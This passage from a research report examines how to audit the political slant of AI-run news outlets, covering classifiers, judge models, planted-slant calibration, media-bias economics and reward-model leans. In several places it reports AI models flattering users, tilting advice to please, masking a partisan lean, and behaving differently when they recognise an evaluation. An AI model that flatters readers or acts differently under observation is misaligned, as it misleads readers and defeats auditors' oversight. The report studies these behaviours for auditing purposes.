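Suppose the classifier gives "the council rammed through a job-killing wage mandate" a 0.80 probability of being biased. If it gives the rewrite, "the council passed a wage increase", a probability of 0.08, the reduction is 90%.

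This result shows that the rewriting models can remove what the classifier detects, but not that readers would find the articles fairer. In Feroz and Kunst's experiment, replacing emotive words in headlines made no difference to Republican readers. Most of the test sentences came from a collection of Wikipedia edits, and only a few from news articles, including *AutoJourn*'s own.

The classifier doesn't record whether a sentence leans left or right, so a large reduction in bias could increase slant. Suppose a balanced draft contains four loaded sentences favouring each party. If the classifier flags all four on one side but only one on the other, rewriting the flagged sentences leaves three loaded sentences that all favour the same party. The bias score falls even though the article is now slanted.

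Models are also unreliable when they rate their own articles. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) had eight models write political articles and then assess them, and reported that the models preferred Democratic positions. But Trhlik and Stenetorp found that when a judge model rated its own articles, it exaggerated the lean it saw in models' articles generally. For example, Llama 2-Chat tended to rate all the models' articles as right-wing, and its own as the most right-wing.

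### How far the tests are from a live outlet

| Study | Task | Reference point | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trhlik and Stenetorp | Write an article from a short description | Human article on the same event | Trained classifiers and judge models | Left for most post-trained models, slightly left for base models |
| Yoo and Shin | Write an article from ten opinions | Zero on a points scale | GPT-4o's scores for headline, quotations and narrative | Left overall, mainly because of two models |
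| Xia and colleagues | Summarise one article | Original article and the middle of a five-point scale | GPT-5.2's ratings | Towards neutral, with differences between parties |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Summarise one article under political instructions | Left, centre and right labels | Gemini 3 Pro's labels | Towards the centre |
| Huang and colleagues | Merge left, centre and right articles | Mix of articles supplied | Several measures, including a sentence classifier | Away from the centre |
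| Ghosh and colleagues | Rewrite biased sentences | Same sentence before rewriting | The system's own classifier | Less biased, with no left or right recorded |

The browser study is the closest to real use, because it tested publicly available products on articles from real outlets. But the researchers chose the articles, and each summary had a single source. The models that wrote from descriptions and opinions had no search tools, and the opinions were themselves machine-written. *AutoJourn* carries out more of an outlet's workflow than the others, but a person chooses the thread and topic and starts each step.

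*Robo-Reporters* (Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee, 2026) is the nearest laboratory test of agents that find their own sources, though it did not measure political slant. Kraishan and colleagues gave 50 journalism tasks to four agents that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the same search tools but organised the work differently. The single-unit agent cited an average of 4.2 sources per task, and 10% of its citations were to Wikipedia. The agent that divided the work between a researcher, a writer and an editor cited an average of 2.5, and 20% of its citations were to Wikipedia. If the design of an agent changes its sources this much, tests of the model alone can't establish an outlet's slant. However, each agent did each task only once, so some of the difference may be chance. The agents were also given their tasks and did not choose their own stories.

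As of December 2026, no research paper appears to have measured the political slant of an agent-run outlet's archive. Wilde and colleagues scored AI systems' answers to questions about the news, not published articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles published by about 1,500 newspapers in the summer of 2025, but it measured how much of the text came from AI, not its political slant.

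That study does matter for comparisons between an agent and human outlets. An AI detector flagged about 9% of the articles as partly or fully machine-written, with more in small local papers, and the newspapers rarely disclosed the use of AI. If the Harlow Creek agent's human rival also uses a language model, the two may share a slant, which would make the agent look more neutral than it is. Articles from before language models came into use would avoid this problem, but they can't cover the same events. Researchers could instead run a detector on the human articles and check whether the result changes without the flagged ones.

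## Checking that a score measures slant and not something else

An auditor who gives the Harlow Creek agent a slant score of −0.2 has to show that the number reflects the articles' politics and not their length, their subjects or the fact that a machine wrote them. A score is valid if it measures what researchers use it to measure. Studies in which language models answered political questionnaires show that a precise-looking score can easily be invalid.

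### The trouble with questionnaires

The Political Compass Test contains 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents agree or strongly agree, or disagree or strongly disagree, with no neutral option, and their answers place them on economic and social scales. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models. Ten of those studies used prompts meant to force a choice.

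Without such a prompt, even the most compliant of the ten models tested failed to pick an answer for about a quarter of the propositions. Three of the four GPT models never picked an answer, and the fourth did so only once. Models often argued for both sides. Small changes in wording also affected the results. When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion rather than how it "perceives" the propositions, its position on the test's map moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

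On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it chose from a list but mostly disagreed when it wrote freely, for example in a blog post. The opposite change never happened. Some of its apparent opinions may therefore have come from a tendency to agree with whatever the list contained.

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, report that models change their answers when the same question is framed differently, while people don't. Further training on text also changed the models' scores, but politically rich text had no different effect from neutral text. A change in a model's score after training is therefore weak evidence that its politics have changed.

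The problem persists in newer models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and had models vote on Swiss referendums. The models were closest to centrist parties on the referendums, although questionnaires usually place models on the left. Two models voted No on 83% to 94% of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. If most of the proposals had come from one side, this reluctance to change anything would have looked like a political preference.

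Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations where people will use them, repeating the test with variations, and limiting any claim to the setting tested. Scoring an agent's published articles follows much of this advice. But a judge model that labels an article as left, centre or right is answering a multiple-choice question. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that models' labels changed between prompts with the same meaning, especially when the task required interpretation. An auditor should therefore give the judge several equivalent prompts. If the agent averages −0.2 but its score ranges from −0.5 to +0.1 depending on the prompt, the direction of its slant is in doubt.

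### Four checks

*Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026), an economics study of reporters who change newspapers, trained a classifier on news articles that American politicians had shared on Twitter, labeling each article with the politician's party. The researchers then compared scores from the classifier and from a phrase-based method with human ratings of other articles. Both methods correlated positively with the ratings, and the classifier did better.

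Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Dutta and colleagues report that a score based on cable channels' guests showed all three channels moving right after the 2016 election, while their own ratings of what people said on air showed CNN and MSNBC moving left. This could happen if a channel invited more Republicans but criticised them more harshly. Agreement between methods means little if they share a flaw, as when a model judges text written by a model from the same family.

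A usable score should at least separate texts known to differ in slant. In *Journalist Ideology*, opinion articles by Republican politicians scored to the right of those by Democrats at both the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. A harder test is whether the classifier has learned to detect slant or only to recognise outlets. Its average accuracy was 83% when outlets could appear in both the training and test data, and 77% when the test articles came from outlets missing from the training data. The difference could be due to chance, but an auditor should run the same check with agents, because a classifier could learn to recognise an agent's style rather than its slant.

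A slant score should stay the same when an auditor makes irrelevant changes to an article, such as altering its layout or removing its byline. Names need particular care because language models that label documents sometimes fill gaps in the text with what they remember about the people named in it, as *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found. Checking the labels' accuracy doesn't expose this, because the remembered facts are true. A model judging slant could similarly rate a neutral report about a famous senator as right-wing because the senator is right-wing. An auditor could detect this by replacing the senator with an invented one from the same party and scoring the article again. Requiring the model to quote the passages that justify its score also helps.

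If a score captures slant that people can notice, it should predict how readers react. Conservatives should approve of articles with left-leaning scores less than liberals do. Stray and colleagues collected 208,152 ratings of AI answers from people on both sides of contested issues, and an auditor could collect similar ratings for articles. The auditor would need to analyze each side's ratings separately, because an overall average can hide opposing views. In a British survey cited in *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026), for example, 50% of right-wing respondents thought the BBC leaned left, while 41% of left-wing respondents thought it leaned right.

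Readers also need to give their ratings before they see the score. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), an earlier paper on the University of Pennsylvania tool, asked 150 people about the *Wall Street Journal*'s economic coverage. Those who knew the newspaper were almost evenly split between rating the coverage pro-Democratic, pro-Republican and neutral. After seeing that the tool labelled most of the coverage neutral, over two thirds of all participants rated it neutral.

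### When equal scores don't mean equal slant

A score can pass all four checks on human journalism and still fail on machine-written news. For any one kind of text, the relationship between score and slant can be written as a line:

score = *a* + *b* × slant + error

The intercept *a* is the average score of articles with no slant, and the slope *b* is how much the score changes when slant increases by one unit. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, distinguishes two kinds of measurement invariance. Metric invariance requires *b* to be the same for people and machines, while strong invariance requires *a* to be the same too. With only metric invariance, an auditor can compare two agents that share an intercept, but can't tell whether an agent is to the left of a human newspaper.

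The slope is likely to be smaller for machine-written text because post-trained models hedge, use stock phrases and keep an even tone. *DSIPA* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text that relies on such text having steadier sentiment than human writing, even after rewriting. If a judge has learned from human journalism that slanted articles are usually angry, it may score a calm, one-sided article close to the centre.

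The best evidence of such a failure comes from politicians' speeches. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, 2025) trained classifiers to predict the party of 710 members of Congress from their speeches. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite the speeches with neutral instructions such as "rephrase the following text". The classifiers' average F1 score fell from 0.664 to 0.591. Guessing would have scored 0.490, so the rewriting removed about 42% of the classifiers' advantage over guessing. It also made the classifiers more likely to label Republicans as Democrats. Both the slope and the intercept seem to have changed, although the speeches kept most of their meaning.

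That result may exaggerate the measurement problem. If a model replaces "death tax" with "estate tax", it has removed some slant, so the score should change. The three models are also old, and they were editing speeches rather than writing news.

A slant score may partly measure tone, and Dutta and colleagues' work on television doesn't rule this out. They predicted GPT-4o's slant ratings from eight features of each news segment. On a scale from 0 to 100, supporting Republican viewpoints moved the rating 17 points to the right, while inflammatory language moved it only about one point. But inflammatory language could push left-wing segments left and right-wing segments right, and the two effects would cancel out in this calculation. A calmer version of the same segment might still be rated closer to the centre.

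Even small errors matter if they differ between the groups being compared. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes this point about labelling by language models in general. For example, if a judge places human articles 0.1 too far left and machine articles 0.1 too far right, its average error across equal numbers of each is zero, but its estimate of the gap between the two groups is wrong by 0.2.

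### Planting slant of known strength

To measure the two slopes, an auditor can have journalists and the agent write articles that contain a known amount of slant. For the Harlow Creek wage vote, each writer gets a brief with eight true points to include, such as facts, quotations and possible consequences. The planted slant is

planted slant = (points favouring the right − points favouring the left) / 8

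A brief with six points for the left and two for the right therefore has a planted slant of −0.5. The journalists and the agent write from the same briefs in their usual styles, and a checker confirms that every point appears with similar prominence. The auditor scores all the articles and fits one equation:

score = *a* + *b* × *P* + *c* × *M* + *d* × (*P* × *M*) + error

*P* is the planted slant, and *M* is 1 for the agent's articles and 0 for the journalists'. The coefficient *c* is the difference between the intercepts, and *d* is the difference between the slopes. Under strong invariance, both would be zero. Suppose the average scores are as follows:

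| Planted slant | Journalists' articles | Agent's articles |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| +1 | +1.0 | +0.4 |

The slope is 1 for the journalists and 0.4 for the agent, so *d* is −0.6. To put the agent's published articles on the planted scale, the auditor reverses the line:

slant on the planted scale = (score − intercept) / slope = (−0.2 − 0) / 0.4 = −0.5

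If the county paper's raw score is −0.3, its corrected score is also −0.3, because its slope is 1. Correcting the scores therefore moves the agent from the paper's right to its left.

The intercept also affects the corrected slant. If the agent's balanced articles scored −0.1 instead of zero, its corrected slant would be (−0.2 + 0.1) / 0.4 = −0.25, half as large. Every test therefore needs briefs with no planted slant.

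Correcting a score also magnifies its uncertainty. A margin of error of 0.05 in the agent's average becomes 0.125 after division by 0.4. The slope is uncertain too. With 100 test articles spread evenly over the five levels, and scores that typically fall 0.3 from the line, the slope's 95% confidence interval would be about 0.32 to 0.48. That uncertainty alone means the agent's corrected average could be anywhere from −0.63 to −0.42. The briefs should cover many events, since 100 articles about one wage vote would give a good estimate only for wage votes.

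A single correction is unlikely to suit every model. In Kennedy and colleagues' test of slanted summaries, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 95% of Grok 4's left-leaning summaries and 83% of its right-leaning ones, but only 12% and 7% of Qwen 3's. Qwen 3 may have written summaries with little slant. The eight-point brief is meant to prevent this by fixing the content in advance.

Readers who don't know who wrote each article should also rate the test articles. If they find the agent's articles as slanted as the others, the low slope comes from a fault in the score. If they find them less slanted, the agent's style probably makes one-sided content seem milder, and −0.5 describes what the articles contain rather than how they come across.

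The slope may also differ between left and right. Suppose it is 0.5 for left-leaning articles and 0.3 for right-leaning ones. An agent that wrote equal numbers of articles at −0.6 and +0.6 would then have an average score of (−0.30 + 0.18) / 2 = −0.06, so a balanced agent would appear to lean slightly left.

An auditor could plant slant in an open-weight model without giving it any instructions. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in a language model's internal activity that separates Republican text from Democratic text. Strengthening or removing the activity along that direction while the model was writing shifted its output. An auditor could use this method to adjust the amount of slant, but the direction comes from tweets, so it may change an article's vocabulary more than its choice of facts.

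### Other explanations for a score

An outlet can look neutral because it covers neutral subjects. ABC, CBS and NBC spent about three quarters of their airtime on crime and miscellaneous topics, the least partisan categories in Dutta and colleagues' data. However, these broadcasters were also less partisan on every other topic. An auditor can test how much the topic mix matters by applying one outlet's mix to another's scores. Suppose the Harlow Creek agent and the county paper both score −0.6 on wages and 0 on everything else. If wages make up 20% of the agent's articles and 50% of the paper's, they average −0.12 and −0.30. With the paper's mix, the agent would also average −0.30, so the whole difference comes from the topic mix. That difference could still reflect slant in story selection, which has to be measured separately.

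Slant that an agent inherits from its source articles shows up as a correlation between its scores and those of the pages it read. Saved pages allow an auditor to fit the line

article score = added slant + pass-through × average source score

If an agent adds a slant of −0.1 and has a pass-through of 0.7, sources that average −0.4 produce an article at −0.38, of which −0.28 is inherited. An experiment can then show what the agent picks up from its sources. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) separately varies the terminology and the premises of questions to language models. An auditor could likewise change "wage increase" to "wage mandate" throughout a source, or keep the wording and add the assumption that higher wages reduce employment.

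Sometimes the facts favour one side. If the university study found that employment stayed the same, an accurate report will help supporters of the wage rise. A sign of this is that human outlets on both sides also move left when they cover the study. To separate the facts from the agent's slant, the auditor can write a second version of the source in which employment fell. Suppose the agent scores −0.5 with the real study and +0.3 with the invented one. The average of the two, −0.1, is its slant, and the 0.4 on either side of that average is its response to the evidence. An agent that scored −0.5 both times would have a slant of −0.5 and no response to the evidence.

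A score can move when parties change their vocabulary or positions, even if the agent's articles haven't changed. The auditor can detect this by rescoring a fixed set of old articles with each new reference point. If those articles move from 0 to +0.15 and the agent's latest articles move from 0 to +0.10, the agent has actually moved 0.05 to the left. News events can also move a score without a change in slant. *Journalist Ideology* reports that American newspapers as a group drifted left between 2013 and 2018, and that even the *Wall Street Journal* shifted left after the 2016 election. Reporters may have changed, or there may have been more news about Donald Trump of the kind that Democrats like to share.

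An agent might behave differently if its model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises research showing that leading models can tell tests from real use better than chance, but that this often has little effect on what they do. In one of those studies, compliance with requests differed by more than 1% between the two settings for only five of 25 models. This research is mostly about safety, so it may not apply to slant. The warning sign would be articles that are more balanced in reruns than in the agent's archive for the same days. Auditors can reduce the risk by replaying real feeds with the outlet's normal instructions and keeping words such as "bias" and "audit" out of the material.

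### Using the scores in Italy and Croatia

A score developed on American news may not work for Redazione Zero or Moj Kraj. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French. GPT-3.5 scored −5.7 on the economic scale in English, where lower means further left, but −0.9 in French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order when the test was not in English, although some had been almost level. The broad pattern remained when the researchers used new translations.

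Levy Yeyati and colleagues also review contrary work by Weeber and co-authors, who found very few differences across five languages, including Italian but not Croatian. The results evidently depend on the models and the questionnaire, so an auditor has to check each language.

The meaning of left and right also varies by country. Menzner and Leidner note that universal healthcare is a left-wing cause in the United States, but mainstream conservative parties support it in much of Europe. An American judge might therefore score a routine Italian article about hospitals as left-leaning. An auditor can address this by having Italian journalists write new briefs around Italian parties' disagreements, having Italian readers rate the results, and estimating the slopes again. The same process has to be repeated separately for Croatia. Even then, "Redazione Zero is to the left of The Dissent" would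 have no clear meaning, because the two scales would measure different political divides. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which used the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, suggests comparing countries that share a language. For Italian, an auditor could compare Italy with Italian-speaking Switzerland to see whether a difference comes from the language or from national politics.

### How well each kind of measure suits agent-written news

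Measures of story selection depend least on the planted-slant test, because the auditor classifies the original items rather than the agent's prose. The other ratings below assume the auditor compares articles about the same events wherever possible.

| Measure | What it is best for | Main weakness with news agents | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase index | Tracking partisan wording over several months | Post-training may remove the phrases it counts | Poor alone, useful as a second measure |
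| Citation score | Showing whose expertise an agent relies on | Search results and blocked sites affect citations | Fair with a retrieval log, poor without one |
| Story selection | Finding events an agent leaves out | Needs the full feed and a fair measure of newsworthiness | Good with a log, poor without one |
| Readers' comparisons | Measuring slant that people notice | Readers rarely notice missing facts or stories | Good for framing and wording |
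| Expert standards | Explaining what is wrong with an article | High cost, and existing rules cover chatbots' answers | Fair |
| Judge models | Scoring framing in thousands of articles | The slope may be lower for machine-written text | Fair after a planted-slant test, poor before it |

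## Why slant arises: what training supplies and what readers want

An audit can show that the Harlow Creek agent leans left without explaining why. Economists have proposed supply-side and demand-side explanations for slant in newspapers and television. Both apply to news agents, but some mechanisms change when a model does the writing.

### Reporters and owners

Besides pay, many journalists want their stories published, and some want to change what readers think. Baron (2004), in *Persistent Media Bias*, builds a theory of supply-side bias on these motives. A reporter who has investigated a story knows things that readers don't, and can exaggerate some and leave out others. A newspaper could prevent this by controlling its reporters tightly, but reporters will work for less if they have more freedom. Readers suspect that the news is biased, so they rely on it less and won't pay as much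 for it. The newspaper therefore tolerates bias if it saves more on wages than it loses in sales.

Suppose ten reporters at Harlow Creek's county paper would each accept $5,000 a year less in return for the freedom to write stories as they like, which saves the paper $50,000 a year. If readers' scepticism forces the paper to cut its annual subscription by $2, it still comes out ahead with 20,000 subscribers, since it loses $40,000 in subscription revenue, but not with 30,000, since it loses $60,000.

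In Baron's model, a less biased rival doesn't necessarily drive the biased paper out, because the biased paper has lower costs and can charge less. Competition can even produce more bias than a monopoly. His evidence about wages is thin. He notes that American reporters earned $39,160 on average in 2002 and public relations specialists $46,590, but reporters may accept lower pay because they like the work. He defines bias as a departure from the truth, not as a tilt towards a party. One of his main examples is a reporter who exaggerates the risks of genetically modified food.

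Owners are the other classic source of supply-side bias. Baron doubts that owners matter much in the United States, where corporations own the major news organisations and investors push them to maximise profits. In Hungary, where a government-friendly network bought Nagy's former newspaper, owners may well have aims other than profit.

### What readers reward

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers enjoy news that confirms their beliefs but dislike heavy slanting. A reader's satisfaction with a newspaper is

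satisfaction = *u* − *c* × *s*² − *k* × (*d* + *s* − *b*)² − *P*

Here *u* is the basic value of reading the news, *d* is what the data show, *s* is the slant the newspaper adds, *b* is what the reader already believes, and *P* is the price. The coefficient *c* measures how much readers dislike slanting, and *k* measures how much they like confirmation. If all readers share the same belief, the newspaper can charge the most by choosing

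*s* = *k* / (*c* + *k*) × (*b* − *d*)

Suppose Harlow Creek's readers believe that the wage rise will eliminate 100 jobs, while the best data indicate 20. If *k* equals *c*, the most profitable slant is ½ × 80 = 40, so the article leaves the impression that about 60 jobs will be lost. If readers care only about accuracy, both *k* and the slant are zero.

A newspaper can slant a story even if every fact it states is true. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine two reports on a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One has the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quotes a gloomy economist and shows a queue for benefits. The other, headlined "Turnaround in Sight", quotes an optimistic stock market strategist and shows her smiling.

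If readers agree, a second newspaper would slant the news the same way and charge less. If readers disagree, as they do about most politics, the two newspapers divide the market and slant towards opposite extremes. Someone who read both could still piece together an unbiased account, so in this model a variety of readers improves accuracy more than competition alone does.

Slant can also arise when readers want nothing but the truth. In the theory of Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, readers can't observe an outlet's quality directly, so they judge it partly by whether its reports seem plausible. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the wage rise will cost jobs, and an even chance that the county paper is a good one. A good paper is always right, and a bad one guesses. If the paper reports that jobs will go, the reader's confidence that it is good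 rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 62%

If it reports that they won't, 0.2 replaces 0.8 and the reader's confidence falls to about 29%. So even an honest newspaper that has found no job losses has a reason to play the finding down.

The two theories imply different remedies. Readers who judge a newspaper by plausibility will change their minds about it when official employment figures come out, and Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias where readers get such independent evidence. They also predict that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias. Independent evidence and competition would do little for readers who enjoy having their views confirmed.

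### Evidence from newspapers and cable news

To test these explanations, Gentzkow and Shapiro used their phrase index to compare the slant of 429 local newspapers with the politics of their readers and owners. Where Bush's share of the vote was 10 percentage points higher, newspapers scored about 0.015 further right, a little over a third of the typical difference between papers. Differences in readers' politics accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant. Among papers in the same state, readers accounted for 22% and owners for 4%, and the estimate for owners was consistent with zero.

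Most of the variation in the index is noise, and readers' politics would explain roughly half of the rest, so twenty per cent is not as low as it may sound.

A newspaper might also influence its town's politics, which would produce the same correlation. To check, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted each market's politics from church attendance, which is related to how people vote but is unlikely to depend on a local paper's slant. Their estimate of readers' effect on slant was about the same, though less precise.

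They also made a rough calculation that bears on Baron's theory. Moving a typical amount (one standard deviation) away from the most profitable slant would cost a newspaper about 18% of its variable profit, while the salaries of reporters and editors came to about 10%. So for reporters' tastes to outweigh readers' tastes, staff willing to write what readers wanted would have to cost 180% more than local staff. That is hard to believe when journalists move around the country so much. The 18% estimate is imprecise, but a much smaller loss would lead to the same conclusion.

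These results don't rule out owners' influence everywhere. An index that covers a year of news on every subject can miss an owner's interference in the coverage of one subject. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a study in which newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favourably if their parent companies stood to gain from it. They also warn that the findings may not apply in countries with different media laws and institutions, and give Silvio Berlusconi's influence on the Italian media as an example. Redazione Zero's market may therefore work differently from Fresno's.

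Demand explains slant less well on American cable television. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) estimated how much viewers like channels that share their politics, then calculated which slant would have attracted the largest audience for each channel. That slant was quite centrist for CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Fox was far to the right of it, and moving there in 2008 would have added about 35 minutes a week to the channel's average viewing of roughly 60 minutes. Fox's actual slant was close to the one that would have won Republicans the most votes.

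Martin and Yurukoglu decline to conclude from this that the owner gave up viewers for influence, although it looks that way. A smaller audience can be worth more to advertisers, and cable companies may pay more for a channel that differs from its rivals. The calculation also assumes that the other channels would not have reacted.

Their study also shows that demand isn't fixed, so a channel that matches its viewers' politics may have helped to shape them. Fox's channel number varied from town to town for reasons that had little to do with local politics, and people watched Fox more where the number was lower. Among the viewers drawn in by a lower number, watching an extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican share of the vote by an estimated 0.3 percentage points.

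### How training can supply a lean

A model's lean may come from its training text. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) reports that every model it tested scored left of centre on the Political Compass Test, and suggests that this is because they were all trained on similar, politically tilted text. The test is a poor measure, and the models may also resemble one another because developers use similar post-training methods. Evidence about base models is mixed. Rozado found that their wording leaned slightly towards the Democrats, while earlier work by Santurkar and co-authors found that they started further right and moved left with further training. Both results suggest that post-training is a cause of the leftward lean.

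During post-training, developers often train a language model to produce answers that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. Any political preference in the reward model can therefore spread to the language model. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

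Fulay and colleagues suspected that reward models leaned left because of the preferences of the people who had rated the training examples. To test this, they trained new reward models solely to score true statements higher than false ones. They used four collections of facts, including science questions and claims from Wikipedia, and base models of three sizes. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

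The cause of this lean remains unknown. Political content in the facts can't explain it, because there was very little and the researchers removed what they found. They also considered whether false statements and right-leaning ones might share a stylistic feature, such as more negative words. If so, a simple model that learned only from short word sequences would have shown the same lean, but it did so on just one of the four collections, a set of facts that other AI models had written.

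A developer who is only trying to make a model more accurate may give it a political lean by accident. The reward models' preference for left-leaning statements was strongest on subjects such as labour unions and climate, while on taxes they preferred the right-leaning statements. These results do not show that the truth leans left, because the political statements were mostly opinions, and GPT-3.5 wrote them.

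Later research examines what happens before and after this step. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces reward models' preferences to the base models from which developers build them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tests whether a reward model's bias passes into language models trained on the answers it selects. In another of its experiments, the reward has a political setting. At one extreme, it selects the candidate answer that scores highest on conservative argument minus liberal argument, and at the other, the one that scores lowest. The selected answers become training examples, so a developer could select for a lean in either direction.

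Developers' stated goals may also contribute. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the aims of alignment (training models to behave as people want) rest on moral assumptions that correlate with left-leaning principles. These assumptions may explain part of the slant, but "inevitability" is too strong, because Gemma Instruct wrote mostly neutral articles in Trhlik and Stenetorp's test and Grok 4.3's failures under the NewsBench rules mostly leaned right.

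Post-training can also hide a lean without removing it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that alignment training made one language model's output neutral but left partisan structure inside the model. An agent built on such a model might write neutral prose and still favour one side when it picks stories, since developers probably spend more effort on a model's prose than on its news judgement.

The outlet's charter, its personas and the sources it lets the agent search also influence slant. An operator with no political aims can still end up with a slanted set of sources, because many news publishers block AI crawlers while, as *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* points out, some campaign websites stay open to them.

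### Slant without a slanted newsroom

In Baron's model, reporters accept lower pay in exchange for the freedom to slant the news. An AI agent is not paid, so its publisher saves nothing by tolerating its slant. A publisher might choose an AI model because it is cheap and accept whatever slant it has, but the slant does not lower the model's price.

Readers should have more influence over the slant of AI agents than over that of human reporters. Gentzkow and Shapiro expected readers' tastes to prevail over reporters' because replacing reporters costs less than losing readers, and changing an agent's instructions costs almost nothing. But a publisher has to know about a slant before correcting it. An editor can learn a reporter's politics by talking to them, whereas even the developer may not know about a slant that arose by accident in training. Instructions may not be enough either. When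 Trhlik and Stenetorp told models to write right-wing articles, most moved only as far as about the centre.

Outlets that use the same model also share its lean. Suppose the leans of 30 newsrooms vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Their average will typically be within about 0.3 / √30 ≈ 0.05 points of zero, so someone who reads widely gets a fairly balanced picture. If all 30 use a model that adds −0.3 points, the average will be about −0.3, and reading more of them won't remove that shared lean.

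The usual arguments for competition assume that outlets differ. Mullainathan and Shleifer's careful reader can piece together the truth because the two newspapers slant in opposite directions. Gentzkow and Shapiro's prediction about reputation requires independently owned outlets, but 30 separately owned publishers that use the same model do not write independently. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models a reader who hears from one biased source and then gains a second with the opposite bias. The reader is better off if the second source would face a large enough penalty for misreporting, such as lost reputation. When the penalty is small, the second source may add distortions of its own. A second outlet that used the same model as the first would lack the opposite bias that the paper assumes.

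Competition could still reduce slant if publishers choose different models, since models differ in their leans. But readers would have to notice the slant and switch outlets, which they are unlikely to do when the slant comes from omitting stories that no outlet ran.

### How readers' wishes reach the agent

The simplest source of slant is an instruction. An operator who wants subscriptions from Harlow Creek's business owners can tell the agent to write for them, and it may then give more space to menu prices than to rents. An operator who believes the press treats business owners unfairly could give the same instruction. The resulting bias is demand-driven if the operator would rewrite the instruction for a different readership and supply-side if not, but the prompt alone doesn't show which. The metro persona at The Dissent, for instance, could reflect its creator's view of San Francisco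 or a guess about who will read the site.

Data on readers' behaviour provide a second route to slant. The publisher of a printed newspaper knew its total circulation but not which articles sold it. A website can record who opened each story and change the headline within minutes. *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, a research review by Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three ways to personalise news. An outlet can choose different stories for different readers, present the same story with a different headline or picture, or rewrite the text. Generative AI makes the last one affordable. A news agent could write about the diner for one subscriber and the dishwashers for another, and neither would see the other's version.

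People don't always want what they click on, as Capozza and colleagues stress. Someone may open an enraging headline and later wish they hadn't. Subscriptions depend more on lasting satisfaction, but they don't fully free an outlet from the pressure for clicks, because publishers find many new subscribers through social media and other platforms that rank stories by engagement.

A model may also accommodate readers without anyone telling it to. Cheng et al. (2026) found in *Science* that, when asked for personal advice, AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments, flattery also made people keener to use a model again. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one prompted to be still more sycophantic. Users found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable, and they were somewhat less inclined to use it again,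 though that last result was weaker. A comparison with 54 other models showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. Neither study was about news, but together they suggest that the market may reward agreement only up to a point.

### A model of advice that pleases

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) analyses an AI adviser that knows more than the person it advises and aims both to be accurate and to have the person feel well off after hearing the advice. The second aim gives the adviser a reason to tilt its message towards what the person would like to be true, and makes the message respond less to the facts.

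A simplified version of the idea is

advice = tilt + *r* × (the true state of affairs) + noise

A fully responsive adviser has an *r* of 1 and no tilt. A reader who knows that an agent always makes wage rises look a little better than they are can subtract the tilt. But if *r* falls to 0.5 and the noise stays the same, the variance in the message that comes from the facts falls to a quarter of what it was, and even a shrewd reader cannot restore it. In Egorov and Sonin's model, too, sophisticated people see through the predictable political part of the advice but still learn less. People who underestimate the adviser's wish to please mistake agreement for information, and their political preferences then distort their beliefs about facts.

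Egorov and Sonin find that more sophisticated readers may interpret a message better but receive a worse one, so sophistication can backfire. Better-informed people, by contrast, get advice that is more accurate and less slanted.

In the model, distortion matters most when people's wishes and beliefs diverge. This is the most surprising result, because the usual worry about echo chambers is that the most distorted advice will go to people who already believe what they would like to believe. For example, a union member in Harlow Creek might support the wage rise but fear that it will lead to job losses. Reassurance would please her more than it would please a supporter who was never worried, so the adviser presumably has more to gain by offering it.

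The model describes advice to one person, but a single article can't please readers who want opposite things. So the model fits a news agent best when the agent rewrites each story for each subscriber, or when nearly all of an outlet's readers want to hear the same thing.

### When reactions become training data

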